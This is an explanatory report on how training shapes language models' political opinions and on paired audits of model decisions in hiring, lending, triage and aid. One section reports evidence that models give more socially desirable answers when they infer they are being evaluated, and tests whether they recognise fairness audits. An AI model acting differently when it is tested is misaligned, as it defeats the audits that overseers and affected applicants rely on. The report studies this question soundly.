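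Researchers also disagree about whether base models lean. Ceron and colleagues found that the base version of OLMo 3 leaned the same way as the finished assistant. An earlier study by Rozado, as Czolgowski and Iyasele describe it, found base models comparatively neutral and attributed the lean to post-training. Both results could be right, because many base models give near-random answers, which average out near the middle. The same problem complicates OpinionQA's comparison of base and post-trained models.

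### Example conversations and written rules

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the base model on example requests and good replies. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) isolates this stage by training the same four base models on each of two sets of examples, WildChat and Alpaca. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, while Alpaca contains tasks and replies generated by a language model. At intervals during training, the researchers asked each model 550 questions about values, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

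Training one Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, within the first tenth of the training. Training on Alpaca left that share almost unchanged and raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points. Both shifts matched the data, since 72 percent of the WildChat texts on immigration were neutral and 67 percent of the Alpaca texts were supportive. Nobody designed either dataset to teach political views. This is the clearest causal evidence for any stage of training, although it covers only small models and does not test the effect of pre-training.

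Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat is neutral because GPT-3.5 tended to avoid taking sides. If so, other models trained on WildChat's conversations acquired one company's policy for its own chatbot.

Developers put such policies in written guidelines, and some train models on them directly. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model revises and compares answers according to written principles, which replaces some of the human rating. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, object that fixing the principles in advance bypasses disagreement among people. Outsiders mostly have to infer how a guideline affects a model's opinions, because they cannot retrain a commercial model without it. A company rule is probably why a chatbot stresses that it has no political opinions, but a lean on immigration could come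 from any stage of training.

### The raters

Developers next collect people's ratings of the model's replies. To find out whether it matters who the raters are, Ali and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to prompts related to gender. People who rated the same reply gave it different scores in about 85 percent of cases, and men rated the replies as 18 percent less toxic than women did.

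The researchers then fine-tuned seven models separately on the ratings of different groups, with equal numbers of ratings from each. Replies from models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those from models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about five points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives'. The raters' group therefore affects the model, but these effects are small and concern tone. The experiment does not measure how much of a model's political lean comes from its raters.

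The way the researchers combined conflicting ratings had a larger effect. Training on the average rating of each reply cut toxicity by 0.229 on a scale from 0 to 1, while training on the majority's rating cut it by 0.158. Keeping every individual rating cut it slightly more than averaging did, by 0.242, though it also gave the models more examples to learn from.

Raters can also choose only among the answers they see. If those answers all express similar views, even a perfectly representative panel cannot show a preference for a view that is missing. Ali and colleagues cite a comparison in which the preferences of 21 models varied much less than those of 15,000 people in five countries.

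### How reward training turns 60/40 into 98/2

Developers often use the ratings to train a reward model, a second program that scores answers by how much people would like them. These scores can themselves misrepresent people. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models match several demographic groups poorly. But even a reward model that captures the raters' preferences perfectly can lead to a lopsided assistant.

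Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer answer A, which supports a policy, and 40 prefer answer B, which opposes it. The standard method assumes that people prefer A with probability eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ), where a and b are the rewards of the two answers. For this to equal 60 percent, a must exceed b by ln(60/40), or 0.405. The developer then trains the assistant to earn the highest possible average reward. If the assistant gives answer A with probability p, that average is b + 0.405p, which is highest when p is 1. The assistant therefore earns the most reward by always giving answer A, and the same would be true if the raters had split 51/49.

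In practice, developers add a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before reward training. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, analyse the best result that a model can reach under this penalty. For the two answers in the example, it is:

odds of A after training = odds of A before training × (60/40)^(1/β)

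If the model starts out evenly split and β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives answer A 98 percent of the time. The table shows this percentage for other starting points and penalties.

| Before reward training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 69 | 98 | 100 |
| 80 | 86 | 90 | 99.6 | 100 |
| 20 | 27 | 36 | 94 | 100 |

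Only one of these combinations reproduces the raters' split. A weak penalty exaggerates the majority's preference, while a strong one preserves the model's existing lean. If β is 1 and the model gives answer A 20 percent of the time before training, it gives answer B 73 percent of the time afterward, even though most raters prefer A.

The table assumes that training continues to the optimum, though developers can stop earlier, and that raters compared answers that take different sides. Bhatia and colleagues found that in two widely used collections of rated answers, the preferred and rejected replies differed mostly in style. They conclude that reward training on such data hardly changes a model's stances. Their results include some exceptions. The share of supportive answers on climate change rose by 20 percentage points with one of the three training methods they tried and by 27 with another.

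They also created 9,453 pairs of answers that took opposite sides. Direct preference optimization, a method that learns from such pairs without a separate reward model, raised one model's support for immigration by 53 points when the supportive answer was preferred. The method with a reward model and a penalty moved it by two points at most, although a weaker penalty allowed larger shifts. Reward training can therefore produce very one-sided answers, but neither study measures how much it contributes to one-sided answers from commercial chatbots.

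### Information that does not reach the answer

*What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, a paper by Jahanparast, Hong and Chang for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, found that models contain more information about the opinions of demographic groups than their answers reflect. A lack of information is therefore not the main reason they answer badly on a group's behalf. The researchers prompted models to answer as members of 22 demographic groups and recorded the models' internal states, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. They then trained a simple statistical model, called a probe, to predict each group's real survey answers from these numbers. The probe's predictions matched the human answer distributions 52 to 66 percent better than the models' own outputs did.

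The researchers traced the discrepancy to the model's last step, which converts its internal state into a probability for each token. According to Papernotes' online summary of the paper, *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, retraining only this step achieved 75 to 78 percent of the improvement from fine-tuning throughout the network.

A probe learns from survey data how widely people's answers usually spread, so part of its advantage may come from correcting overconfident answers in general. The *Speak vs. Know* experiments by Liu and colleagues also suggest this. When three open models answered on behalf of particular countries, the option to which they assigned the highest percentage differed from the one they would choose on 37 percent of questions. Yet both options were about equally close to the most common answer in the country. The stated percentages did better overall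 because they were more spread out. On a scale where 0 puts everything on one option and 1 is an even split, people's answers averaged 0.77, the stated percentages 0.83 to 0.87, and the models' answer probabilities 0.17 to 0.51.

Other research on internal states has had more mixed results. *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) plotted the internal states of 500 simulated people and found that they spread out in the middle layers and bunched together again in the upper ones. This need not contradict the probe results, because states can lie close together and still differ enough for a probe to separate them. *Reading Between the Tokens* (Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) ran a test on six national elections and found that internal states predicted preferences better than outputs did only some of the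 time.

If the information is already present, adding more text about poorly represented groups may do little to restore the missing disagreement. The results do not show which stage of training made the last step inaccurate. Reward training is a plausible cause, but Liu and colleagues tested only post-trained models, so they could not compare the discrepancy before and after reward training. The findings also do not explain why models' default answers are closer to those of educated and less religious people. A model could contain accurate information about every group and still answer like one particular group when the prompt does not specify any.

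### Remedies and their measured effects

The most direct remedy is to fine-tune a model on survey results, so that the probability it gives each option approaches the share of people who chose it. SubPOP, a dataset built for this purpose, contains about 69,000 combinations of a group and a question. Jahanparast and colleagues report that their probe was competitive with fine-tuning while using nearly one three-hundredth of the computation, so both remedies seem to remove around half of the mismatch or more. Both need real survey answers to learn from and may do worse on topics that no survey has covered.

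Improving a model's match with some groups can worsen it with others. Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned a Polish model, Bielik, on the five groups whose answers it reproduced worst, using fewer than 1,200 examples. The mismatch fell by 16.8 percent, and all five groups benefited. But the worst-matched groups changed from older Americans to older Chinese people, while an average score would have shown only the improvement.

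Xiao and colleagues change the reward training itself, replacing the usual penalty with a term that rewards the model for spreading its probability over several answers. They prove that the optimal model then splits its answers exactly as the reward model does, such as 60/40. In tests on two small models, a practical version reduced the mismatch with the reward model by 29 and 41 percent. But the method reproduces the raters' preferences, so it would match the public only if the raters did.

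Developers can also adjust a model's answers without changing the model. Raising the temperature spreads the answers out but cannot change which one is most likely. Liu and colleagues instead average the model's answer probabilities with its stated percentages. The most likely option in this average matched the model's actual choice 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 71.6 percent for the stated percentages alone. But the distance from the human distribution grew from 28.8 to 33.8 percent.

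Prompting is the easiest remedy and the least dependable. Czolgowski and Iyasele report that naming a country in the prompt brought later GPT models closer to the population in 71 to 81 percent of the countries that Tao and colleagues tested. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) shows how such an improvement can mislead. In the study, models rated texts in the role of 11 demographic profiles, such as Black women. The models' politeness ratings started too low, and the role prompts tended to raise them, bringing them closer to people's ratings. But only five of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction that the group actually differed from the average. For offensiveness, the prompts tended to make post-trained models less accurate.

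### Three kinds of pluralism

All these remedies are meant to make a model match some group of people, which is only one way for it to respect disagreement. Sorensen and colleagues (2024), whose proposals Ali and colleagues summarise, distinguish three ways. An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the Overton window (the range of positions a society treats as acceptable), presents the range of reasonable views in its answer. A steerable model adopts a particular view when the user asks for it. A distributional model gives each answer as often as the population does.

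Suppose 60% of people support banning cars from a city centre and 40% oppose it, and 100 of them ask a chatbot about the ban. An Overton-pluralistic chatbot gives all 100 the main arguments on both sides. A steerable one helps a shopkeeper write a letter against the ban and a cyclist write one in favour. A distributional one argues for the ban in about 60 conversations and against it in about 40. Taken together, its answers match the split in the population, but each user sees only one side, chosen at random.

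That makes distributional pluralism suitable for synthetic respondents, where the researcher sees all the answers together, but poorly suited to a chatbot that advises people one at a time. The other two kinds also have weaknesses. One requires somebody to decide which views are reasonable enough to include, and a steerable model can reinforce whatever its user already believes.

### The argument over matching the public

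One argument for matching the public is that a model's answers always have some distribution, and if the public does not determine it, unelected web writers, hired raters and company employees do. A survey provides a standard that outsiders can check. It also represents minorities in proportion to their numbers, whereas reward training can eliminate their views entirely. Xiao and colleagues add a practical argument. A restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know whether its customers are split 90/10 or 20/80, and a model that exaggerates majorities would mislead it.

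One objection to matching is that majorities can be prejudiced, and a model that matched them would repeat the prejudice to millions of users. A defender of matching can exclude opinions that deny people basic rights, but developers would then have to decide which opinions those are, and so regain some of the power that matching was supposed to take from them. Constitutions and courts already settle some of these cases, though they rarely address everyday prejudices, such as the belief that men make better executives. Ceron and colleagues raise a similar difficulty about training text. They ask developers to document what the text contains rather than include equal amounts of left-leaning and right-leaning material, because giving every opinion an equal chance could mean including defences of Nazism.

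Populations also differ, and one chatbot serves many of them. A developer could match the chatbot's answers to the distribution of opinion in each user's country, but a national distribution misrepresents most groups within it. If the developer matched narrower and narrower groups, the chatbot would eventually be telling people what others like them already think.

Some questions also have correct answers. In the General Social Survey sample described earlier, 70 percent of people agreed that vaccines are safe. A chatbot that matched the distribution of their answers would fail to say vaccines are safe in 30 out of 100 conversations. Supporters of matching can reasonably reply that it should apply only to questions of value. But many policy questions involve both facts and values. Whether to ban cars from a city centre, for example, depends partly on how the ban would affect air quality and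 trade, which a poll cannot establish.

The most serious objection, in my view of the evidence, would apply even if the public were well informed and free of prejudice.

People's opinions on an issue can differ from their opinions on how a chatbot should discuss it. Someone can support a car ban and still want a chatbot to explain both sides, and Hall's finding that readers prefer unslanted answers suggests that many people do. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whom Ali and colleagues cite, argues that the central task is to find fair procedures for deciding whose values count. On that view, public control would mean asking people how an assistant should behave, and the resulting model could be very different from one that copies their answers on every issue.

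These objections have little force against a simulated survey. For a chatbot that answers individual users, they support Hall's advice to treat questions of value differently from questions of fact. Surveys can still help decide which views an answer should include. If 40 percent of the public holds a view on a question of value, the answer should normally include it, even if every developer and rater disagrees with it.

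## From stated opinions to decisions about people

Survey answers cannot establish whether a model that answers like liberals with doctorates would also favour the applicants and patients whom such people would favour. An opinion question concerns a group or a principle, while a hiring decision concerns one person's file, most of which is about work. People also often act against the values they profess, which psychologists call the value–action gap, and researchers have found a similar gap in language models.

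### Stated values and chosen actions

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) tested seven models on 56 values, such as loyalty and social power, in 132 settings that each combined a country with a topic. Each model stated whether it agreed with a value in a given setting and separately chose between two actions, one that expressed the value and one that rejected it. The answer and the action conflicted in 14 percent of the 7,392 cases for GPT-4o and 19 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with the other five models in between. In one case, a model rejected social power at work in India but chose to make the team's decisions and enforce its deadlines.

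These percentages look small partly because the models endorsed most values in both tasks. Two unrelated sets of answers that each endorsed 80 percent of the values would conflict in only 32 percent of cases (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). When its answers conflicted, GPT-3.5 Turbo had usually rejected a value and then chosen the action that expressed it, while Claude Sonnet 4 had mostly endorsed a value and then not chosen that action. No single correction would therefore predict every model's actions from its stated values. Some of the conflicts are also debatable. For example, one "disloyal" action was to criticise members of one's religious group in public, which a loyal person might also do.

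*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tested models on written advice about personal dilemmas rather than a choice between two actions. A second model identified which of ten values the advice encouraged or discouraged, and the researchers compared the results with the first model's earlier answers about which values it would encourage. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, four models scored between 0.44 and 0.48, and random answers scored about 0.3. Having the model reason in writing first lowered the score for three of the four, including GPT-4o, and raised it slightly for Gemini 3 Flash.

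Questionnaires about prejudice may predict behaviour even less well. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) compared models' scores on tests of sexism and racism with their behaviour in other tasks, and found weak or negative correlations. Some of the models that behaved worst had the best test scores. An employer who chose a model by its questionnaire results could therefore end up with a more prejudiced one.

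### Stigmatised illnesses

A 2026 study in *Nature Health* by Xi Wang, Yujia Zhou and Guangyu Zhou found a similar gap between the opinions models state about illness and how they judge people who are ill. Bucci (2026) reports in *Lo stigma sociale di certe diagnosi e l'incognita IA* that six models gave less stigmatising answers on standard questionnaires than the 56,612 people used as a benchmark. The researchers also wrote 51 situations and changed only the health condition of the person described. Across 61,200 decisions, the models judged people with mental disorders, HIV or hepatitis B systematically differently from a healthy person in the same situation. They tended to associate HIV and psychiatric conditions with danger or social distance, and back pain and high blood pressure with pity or reduced competence.

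Bucci suggests that safety training teaches models to avoid openly stigmatising statements but does not remove less visible associations. The study compares models with people only on the questionnaires, so it does not show that models stigmatise patients more than people do in the same situations. A diagnosis, like a patient's age, can also be relevant to a decision, in which case a difference in decisions is not necessarily unfair.

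Models can express stigma when asked directly about people. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (2025), models read short descriptions of people and answered questions about them. Most gave answers at least as stigmatising about schizophrenia and alcohol dependence as about depression or everyday troubles, and newer, larger models did no better than older ones. Xu and Hu (2026) found that GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B scored higher on stigma scales in Chinese than in English.

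Indirect measures may predict a model's decisions better than its stated opinions do. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, gave ten models a version of the Implicit Association Test, which measures how strongly the test-taker associates groups with good or bad attributes. Stronger associations predicted more discriminatory choices in medical tasks. Testing a model on actual decisions is still the most direct way to find out how it decides.

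### How a paired audit works

Researchers used paired audits to study employers before language models existed. In an American experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha and counted the callbacks.

To audit a model, a researcher starts with a file that contains everything relevant to the decision and no clue to the applicant's group. The researcher makes two copies, puts a different name on each, and submits them in separate conversations with the same instructions. Any difference between the two decisions must come from the name or from chance. Repeating the request many times averages out chance variation in the model's answers but shows only how the model treats that one file, so the audit needs many files. It also needs many names, because a single name may suggest age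 or social class as well as race.

Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 files, each once under a White-sounding name and once under a Black-sounding one. The model shortlists both copies of 500 files and neither copy of 400. It shortlists only the White-named copy of 60 files and only the Black-named copy of 40. It therefore shortlists 56 percent of the White-named copies and 54 percent of the Black-named ones, a callback gap of two percentage points.

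Only the 100 files with split decisions contribute to the gap, and their number determines its uncertainty. The standard error is approximately the square root of 100 divided by 1,000, or one percentage point, which gives a 95 percent interval from about 0 to 4 points. If the auditor had used a different 1,000 files for each group, the interval around the same gap would have run from −2.4 to 6.4 points. Pairing makes small differences easier to detect because differences in strength between files no longer add noise.

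### Names, labels and answer formats

An auditor can indicate a person's group with a name or state it outright. Rozado (2026) tested both methods in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank. Twenty models chose between a man and a woman in 12 situations where being chosen was desirable, such as a promotion or a mortgage. Each pair of files appeared twice, with the genders swapped. The models chose the woman 56.4 percent of the time when the file stated the gender and 54.1 percent when only the name indicated it.

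The models chose White candidates slightly less often when the file stated everyone's ethnicity, but not when it gave only names. A model that treats names equally may still respond to an explicit label. Other clues, such as dialect, can have the opposite effect. Hofmann and colleagues found in 2024 that models made positive statements about African Americans but had strongly negative associations with text in African American dialect.

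The format of the model's answer also affects how much a small preference changes the outcome. Suppose the model's probabilities slightly favour one of two equally good applicants. If it rates them separately from 1 to 5, both may get a 4. If it makes a yes-or-no decision on each, the preference affects only applicants close to the cut-off. If it has to rank the two, it may put the same one first every time, and if there is only one interview, that applicant gets it.

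Nghiem and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 favored women when choosing from several candidates, but proposed lower salaries for women when given one candidate at a time. The two tasks differed in both the question and the number of candidates, so the results don't show which caused the reversal.

### FairFund-Bench

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, July 2026) reviews eight earlier audits of this kind. Two found that models favoured women or ethnic minorities, four found the opposite, and two found a mixture. The audits used different models, files and questions. To isolate the effect of the question, Lukk gave 14 models the same 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, in several formats.

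When the models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, requests with Black names scored 0.09 points higher than those with White names. Hispanic and Asian names also had small advantages. When the models ranked several requests together, requests with Asian names placed 0.067 positions lower than those with White names. Hispanic names may have had a smaller disadvantage, and Black names had no disadvantage. The same models could therefore appear to favour or penalise Asian claimants depending on whether they rated or ranked the requests, although both effects were very small.

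A third task was to divide $10,000 among the claimants. In transparent tests, which repeated one request under names from different racial groups, the typical model always gave everyone the same amount. In disguised tests, the requests also described different circumstances, with names and circumstances balanced across the whole set. The typical model then split the money equally only 2 percent of the time. The average gap between White claimants and the other groups was $36 in the transparent tests and $121 in the disguised ones. Lukk averages the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, so random variation adds to both figures, probably more when the requests differ.

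The reason for the claimant's need mattered much more than the name. People who had lost their income through no fault of their own received $469 more on average than those whose own choices had caused the loss. Those who blamed a stigmatised cause such as drinking received a further $691 less, unless they described steps to recover. Surveys have found that Western publics also judge claimants by how far they are to blame. A model's answers can therefore differ from the public's on many opinion questions while its decisions about who deserves help follow a similar pattern. Lukk did not ask people to divide the same money, so the size of the models' response cannot be compared directly with that of people.

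### 40,726 requests in hiring, lending and triage

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the effect of format carries over to decisions that regulators watch. They took 12 invented files each for hiring, lending and medical triage, and combined every file with 40 names, five for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. They sent 40,726 requests in all to Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated single files from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked four files at a time, with ties allowed.

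The researchers planned 36 comparisons, testing Black, Hispanic and Asian names against White ones, and women's names against men's, in each of the three fields and three formats. If there were no real differences and each comparison had a 5 percent chance of a false positive, they would expect about two false positives on average. They therefore applied a correction that raises the standard of evidence as the number of comparisons grows, and none of the 36 differences was statistically significant after it. In hiring, the callback gap between Black and White names was −0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.2.

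Black-named files scored 0.047 points higher than White-named ones in hiring and 0.045 higher in lending. In triage the difference was 0.003 points. The hiring difference is equivalent to one extra point for about one file in 21. The lending difference does not pass the correction for 36 comparisons, which requires a difference that chance would produce less than once in 720 times. Chance would produce a difference as large as the one in lending about once in 400 times, which would be convincing if it were the only comparison.

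The hiring study tested a prediction, fixed in advance, that Black applicants would do better than White applicants in ratings but worse in rankings, and did not find this reversal. FairFund-Bench had not found a ranking penalty for Black claimants either, so the prediction was broader than its results supported. The two studies' ratings are compatible, because their intervals overlap and both lean towards Black names.

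### Planted disparities and equivalence bounds

An audit can find no disparity because the model treats people equally or because the audit is too weak to detect a difference. Vohra and Ravikiran tested how sensitive their audit was by adding artificial disparities of known size to the triage rankings and running the same analysis. It estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and a disparity of 0.25 as 0.19, both clearly above zero. It estimated a disparity of 0.10 as 0.08, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.22, which includes zero. The method therefore reliably detects disparities of 0.25 or more, but not disparities as small as those in FairFund-Bench.

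They also used equivalence tests, which check whether the data can rule out a difference as large as a margin chosen in advance. The data rule it out if the whole interval around the estimate lies within the margin. The margins were the differences found in FairFund-Bench, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. In hiring, the data rule out a rating difference of 0.084 points or more between Black and White names. This narrowly excludes a difference as large as the one in FairFund-Bench, but a difference half that size remains possible.

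For hiring rankings, the first interval was too wide to be useful. The researchers then collected additional rankings, four times as many as in the first set, which put any difference below 0.052 positions. They disclose that they decided to do so after seeing the first result. In lending and triage, the rankings could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively, so a penalty as small as FairFund-Bench's could have gone undetected in either.

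Names were the only indication of race and gender, and 12 files per field is a small sample, regardless of how many names were used with each file. The prompts were minimal, and reasoning was off for every model except Gemini, where it cannot be turned off. When the researchers turned reasoning on for two models, the advantage of Black names in hiring ratings fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points, although the intervals overlap.

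### Recognised tests and first places

Models may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* cites evidence that models give more socially desirable survey answers when they infer that someone is evaluating them. In a new conversation, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model the requests it had received earlier and asked what the requests were for, first with a list of possible purposes and then as an open question. The table gives the results for the four kinds of ranking, in percent.

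| Files ranked together | Ranked as tied | Called a fairness test, from a list | Called a fairness test, open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One file, names from four racial groups | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| One file, different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Different files, names from four racial groups | 0 | 70 | 2 |
| Different files, names from a single group | 0 | 74 | 5 |

The requests in the last row do not compare groups, yet the models called most of them fairness tests when the list of answers included that option. The list evidently prompted them to choose it, so the open question is the better measure. On the open question, the models nearly always identified the transparent tests and hardly ever identified the disguised ones.

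Models tied files that differed only in a name and files that differed only in a hobby. They had no racial preference to hide in the hobby comparison, so the ties do not show that models hide one when they notice a test. Equal ranks are the right answer for equal files. FairFund-Bench found that models rarely split money equally among otherwise identical people with different reasons for needing it, but those reasons were relevant to the decision, so the result is a poor comparison for tests that change only a name. Ties in a transparent test also do not show how a model treats applicants whose files differ, as real applicants' files do.

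The order of the files also affected the rankings. The file listed first gained 0.11 positions, equivalent to moving up one place in one of every nine rankings. This is about twice the largest difference between groups in the rankings, but the uncertainty is too great to conclude that order matters more. In Rozado's experiments, the models chose the first of two people 57.2 percent of the time when being chosen was desirable. A tool that lists applicants alphabetically could therefore create a difference between ethnic groups, because their surnames are distributed differently over the alphabet. Randomising the order and averaging several runs would largely remove the problem.

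A mistake in the audit can also look like discrimination by the model. When Vohra and Ravikiran tried a reworded instruction, applicants with Black names seemed to lose 0.32 points, but the test schedule had accidentally put those names on weaker files. When they compared the same files under both names, the difference was −0.01.

### What an audit of one prompt can certify

A well-designed paired audit can support a claim such as "with this model version, these instructions and files like these, changing the name alters the average rating by less than 0.084 points." That is good evidence against large-scale discrimination by name for an employer who uses exactly that set-up. The evidence does not extend to an updated model, whose results can differ in direction as well as size, or to a tool whose input includes photographs, dialect or an explicit statement of ethnicity.

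A rating difference also does not translate directly into a callback gap. Suppose an employer interviews everyone rated at least 4, and a change of name raises the ratings of 47 files in 1,000 by one point. If all 47 rise from 3 to 4, the callback gap is 4.7 percentage points, but if they rise from 1 to 2, there is no gap. The audit therefore has to include the tool's cut-off and how the recruiter uses the score.

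Even a name-swapping audit of the complete tool would miss rules that give identical applications the same score but disadvantage a group. If a tool deducts points for career breaks, a man and a woman with the same break lose the same number of points, and swapping their names changes nothing. But if the women who apply are more likely than the men to have taken breaks, a smaller share of them will get interviews. To detect this, the employer has to compare the outcomes of real applicants by group, as Rozado recommends. It then has to decide whether career breaks are relevant to the job.

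## Hiring tools

Large employers handle applications with an applicant tracking system, software that collects résumés, builds a profile of each candidate and records who moves on to the next stage. Language models can do several jobs inside such a system. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) describes tools that extract skills and job histories to match people with vacancies, and others that check a résumé against qualifications a recruiter has approved. The model may return a yes or no, a score, a list of qualifications found and missing, or a ranking. Other AI products score video interviews or search a database to suggest people who have not applied.

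Figures on how many employers use AI hiring tools are unreliable. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) repeats a claim that about 90 percent of employers filter or rank candidates with AI. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) repeats a claim that 99 percent of Fortune 500 companies use algorithms and AI in hiring. Neither figure separates language models from older software. Castleman and colleagues suspect that many smaller companies and public agencies use general-purpose models without adapting them, though business secrecy makes this hard to check. If they are right, audits that give a general-purpose model a short prompt come fairly close to what some employers do. They are a weaker guide to specialised products, and most cover only résumé screening, not interviews.

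### How employers treat the same names

The human baseline comes from experiments with invented applicants. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent résumés in response to newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Applicants with White-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, and a better résumé helped White-named applicants more than Black-named ones.

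For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 Fortune 500 companies. The companies contacted 24 percent of the applicants within 30 days. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, and a graduation date that implied an age over 40 lowered it by 0.6 points. On average, companies contacted men and women equally often, but some favoured men and others favoured women. The fifth of companies that discriminated most against Black applicants accounted for nearly half of the contacts those applicants lost across all the companies.

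### Fourteen models in the recruiter's place

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) repeated this experiment with 14 language models in place of the employers. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. The researchers gave each model one candidate at a time and told it to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to offering a telephone interview. They set the temperature to zero.

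GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 of 24,024 pairs. It advanced only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The callback gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. Its standard error is about (√1,396) / 24,024, or 0.16 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Gao and colleagues call this gap larger than the human one, which they give as 1.6 points, but Kline and colleagues' own figure is 2.1, which makes the two gaps about equal. Their effects on applicants still differ, because GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91 percent of all candidates while the employers contacted only 24 percent. Black-named applicants lost about one contact in 12 because of the employers' gap and about one advancement in 43 because of the model's.

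The table gives the results for all 14 models. Positive gaps favour White names or men, and negative gaps favour Black names or women.

| Model | Advanced (percent) | Gap by race (points) | 95 percent interval | Gap by gender (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91 | +2.12 | +1.82 to +2.43 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78 | −0.14 | −0.48 to +0.21 | +0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52 | −0.16 | −0.40 to +0.07 | −0.53 |
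| GPT-oss-120b | 13 | −0.16 | −0.61 to +0.27 | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | −0.35 | −0.73 to +0.02 | −5.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40 | −0.37 | −0.73 to −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58 | −0.40 | −0.75 to −0.07 | no result |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48 | −0.61 | −0.87 to −0.35 | −1.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53 | −0.67 | −0.87 to −0.47 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46 | −0.70 | −0.94 to −0.44 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44 | −1.04 | −1.42 to −0.66 | −2.12 |
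| Qwen3.5 397B | 49 | −1.04 | −1.32 to −0.73 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65 | −1.60 | −1.91 to −1.29 | −0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 | −3.01 | −3.50 to −2.51 | −0.84 |

Of the 13 later models, seven clearly favoured Black names and four showed no reliable gap. The other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok, showed small gaps that were not statistically significant after correcting for testing 14 models. None favoured White names. Of the 12 later models with results for gender, ten favoured women.

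Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first reversed the bias and then reduced it towards zero as methods improved. OpenAI's models fit this explanation, but GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.5, both from 2026, have larger gaps than GPT-4o-mini from 2024. The claim that older models favoured White names is also based on a single model. The experiment included no base models, so it cannot separate the effect of post-training from that of the training text.

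The result for GPT-3.5-turbo also bears on whether a model's stated opinions carry over into its decisions. In Röttger and colleagues' tests, versions of GPT-3.5 scored as left-wing and libertarian under every wording of the question. Those answers would probably not have led anyone to expect the model to favour White men in hiring.

### Why other audits disagree

Some audits find no difference because they are too small. In Gao and colleagues' 24,024 pairs, GPT-4o-mini treated the two candidates differently about 4 percent of the time and favoured Black names by 0.61 percentage points overall. With the same gap in only 1,000 pairs, the confidence interval would have run from about 0.6 points in favour of White names to 1.8 in favour of Black names, so the difference would not have been significant. Vohra and Ravikiran's audit of five newer models was precise enough to make an average callback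 gap much above half a point unlikely. A preference as strong as GLM-5.1's is therefore probably not typical of those models, though one of them could still have a larger gap than the average.

Other audits find penalties for women or Black applicants, partly because they test a different task. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of them. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that software can rank résumés by similarity to a job description. These models favoured women's names in only 11.1 percent of cases, and Castleman and colleagues cite the same study as evidence of bias against minority groups. Embedding models do not converse with users, so they may not have had the post-training that could explain the chatbots' preferences.

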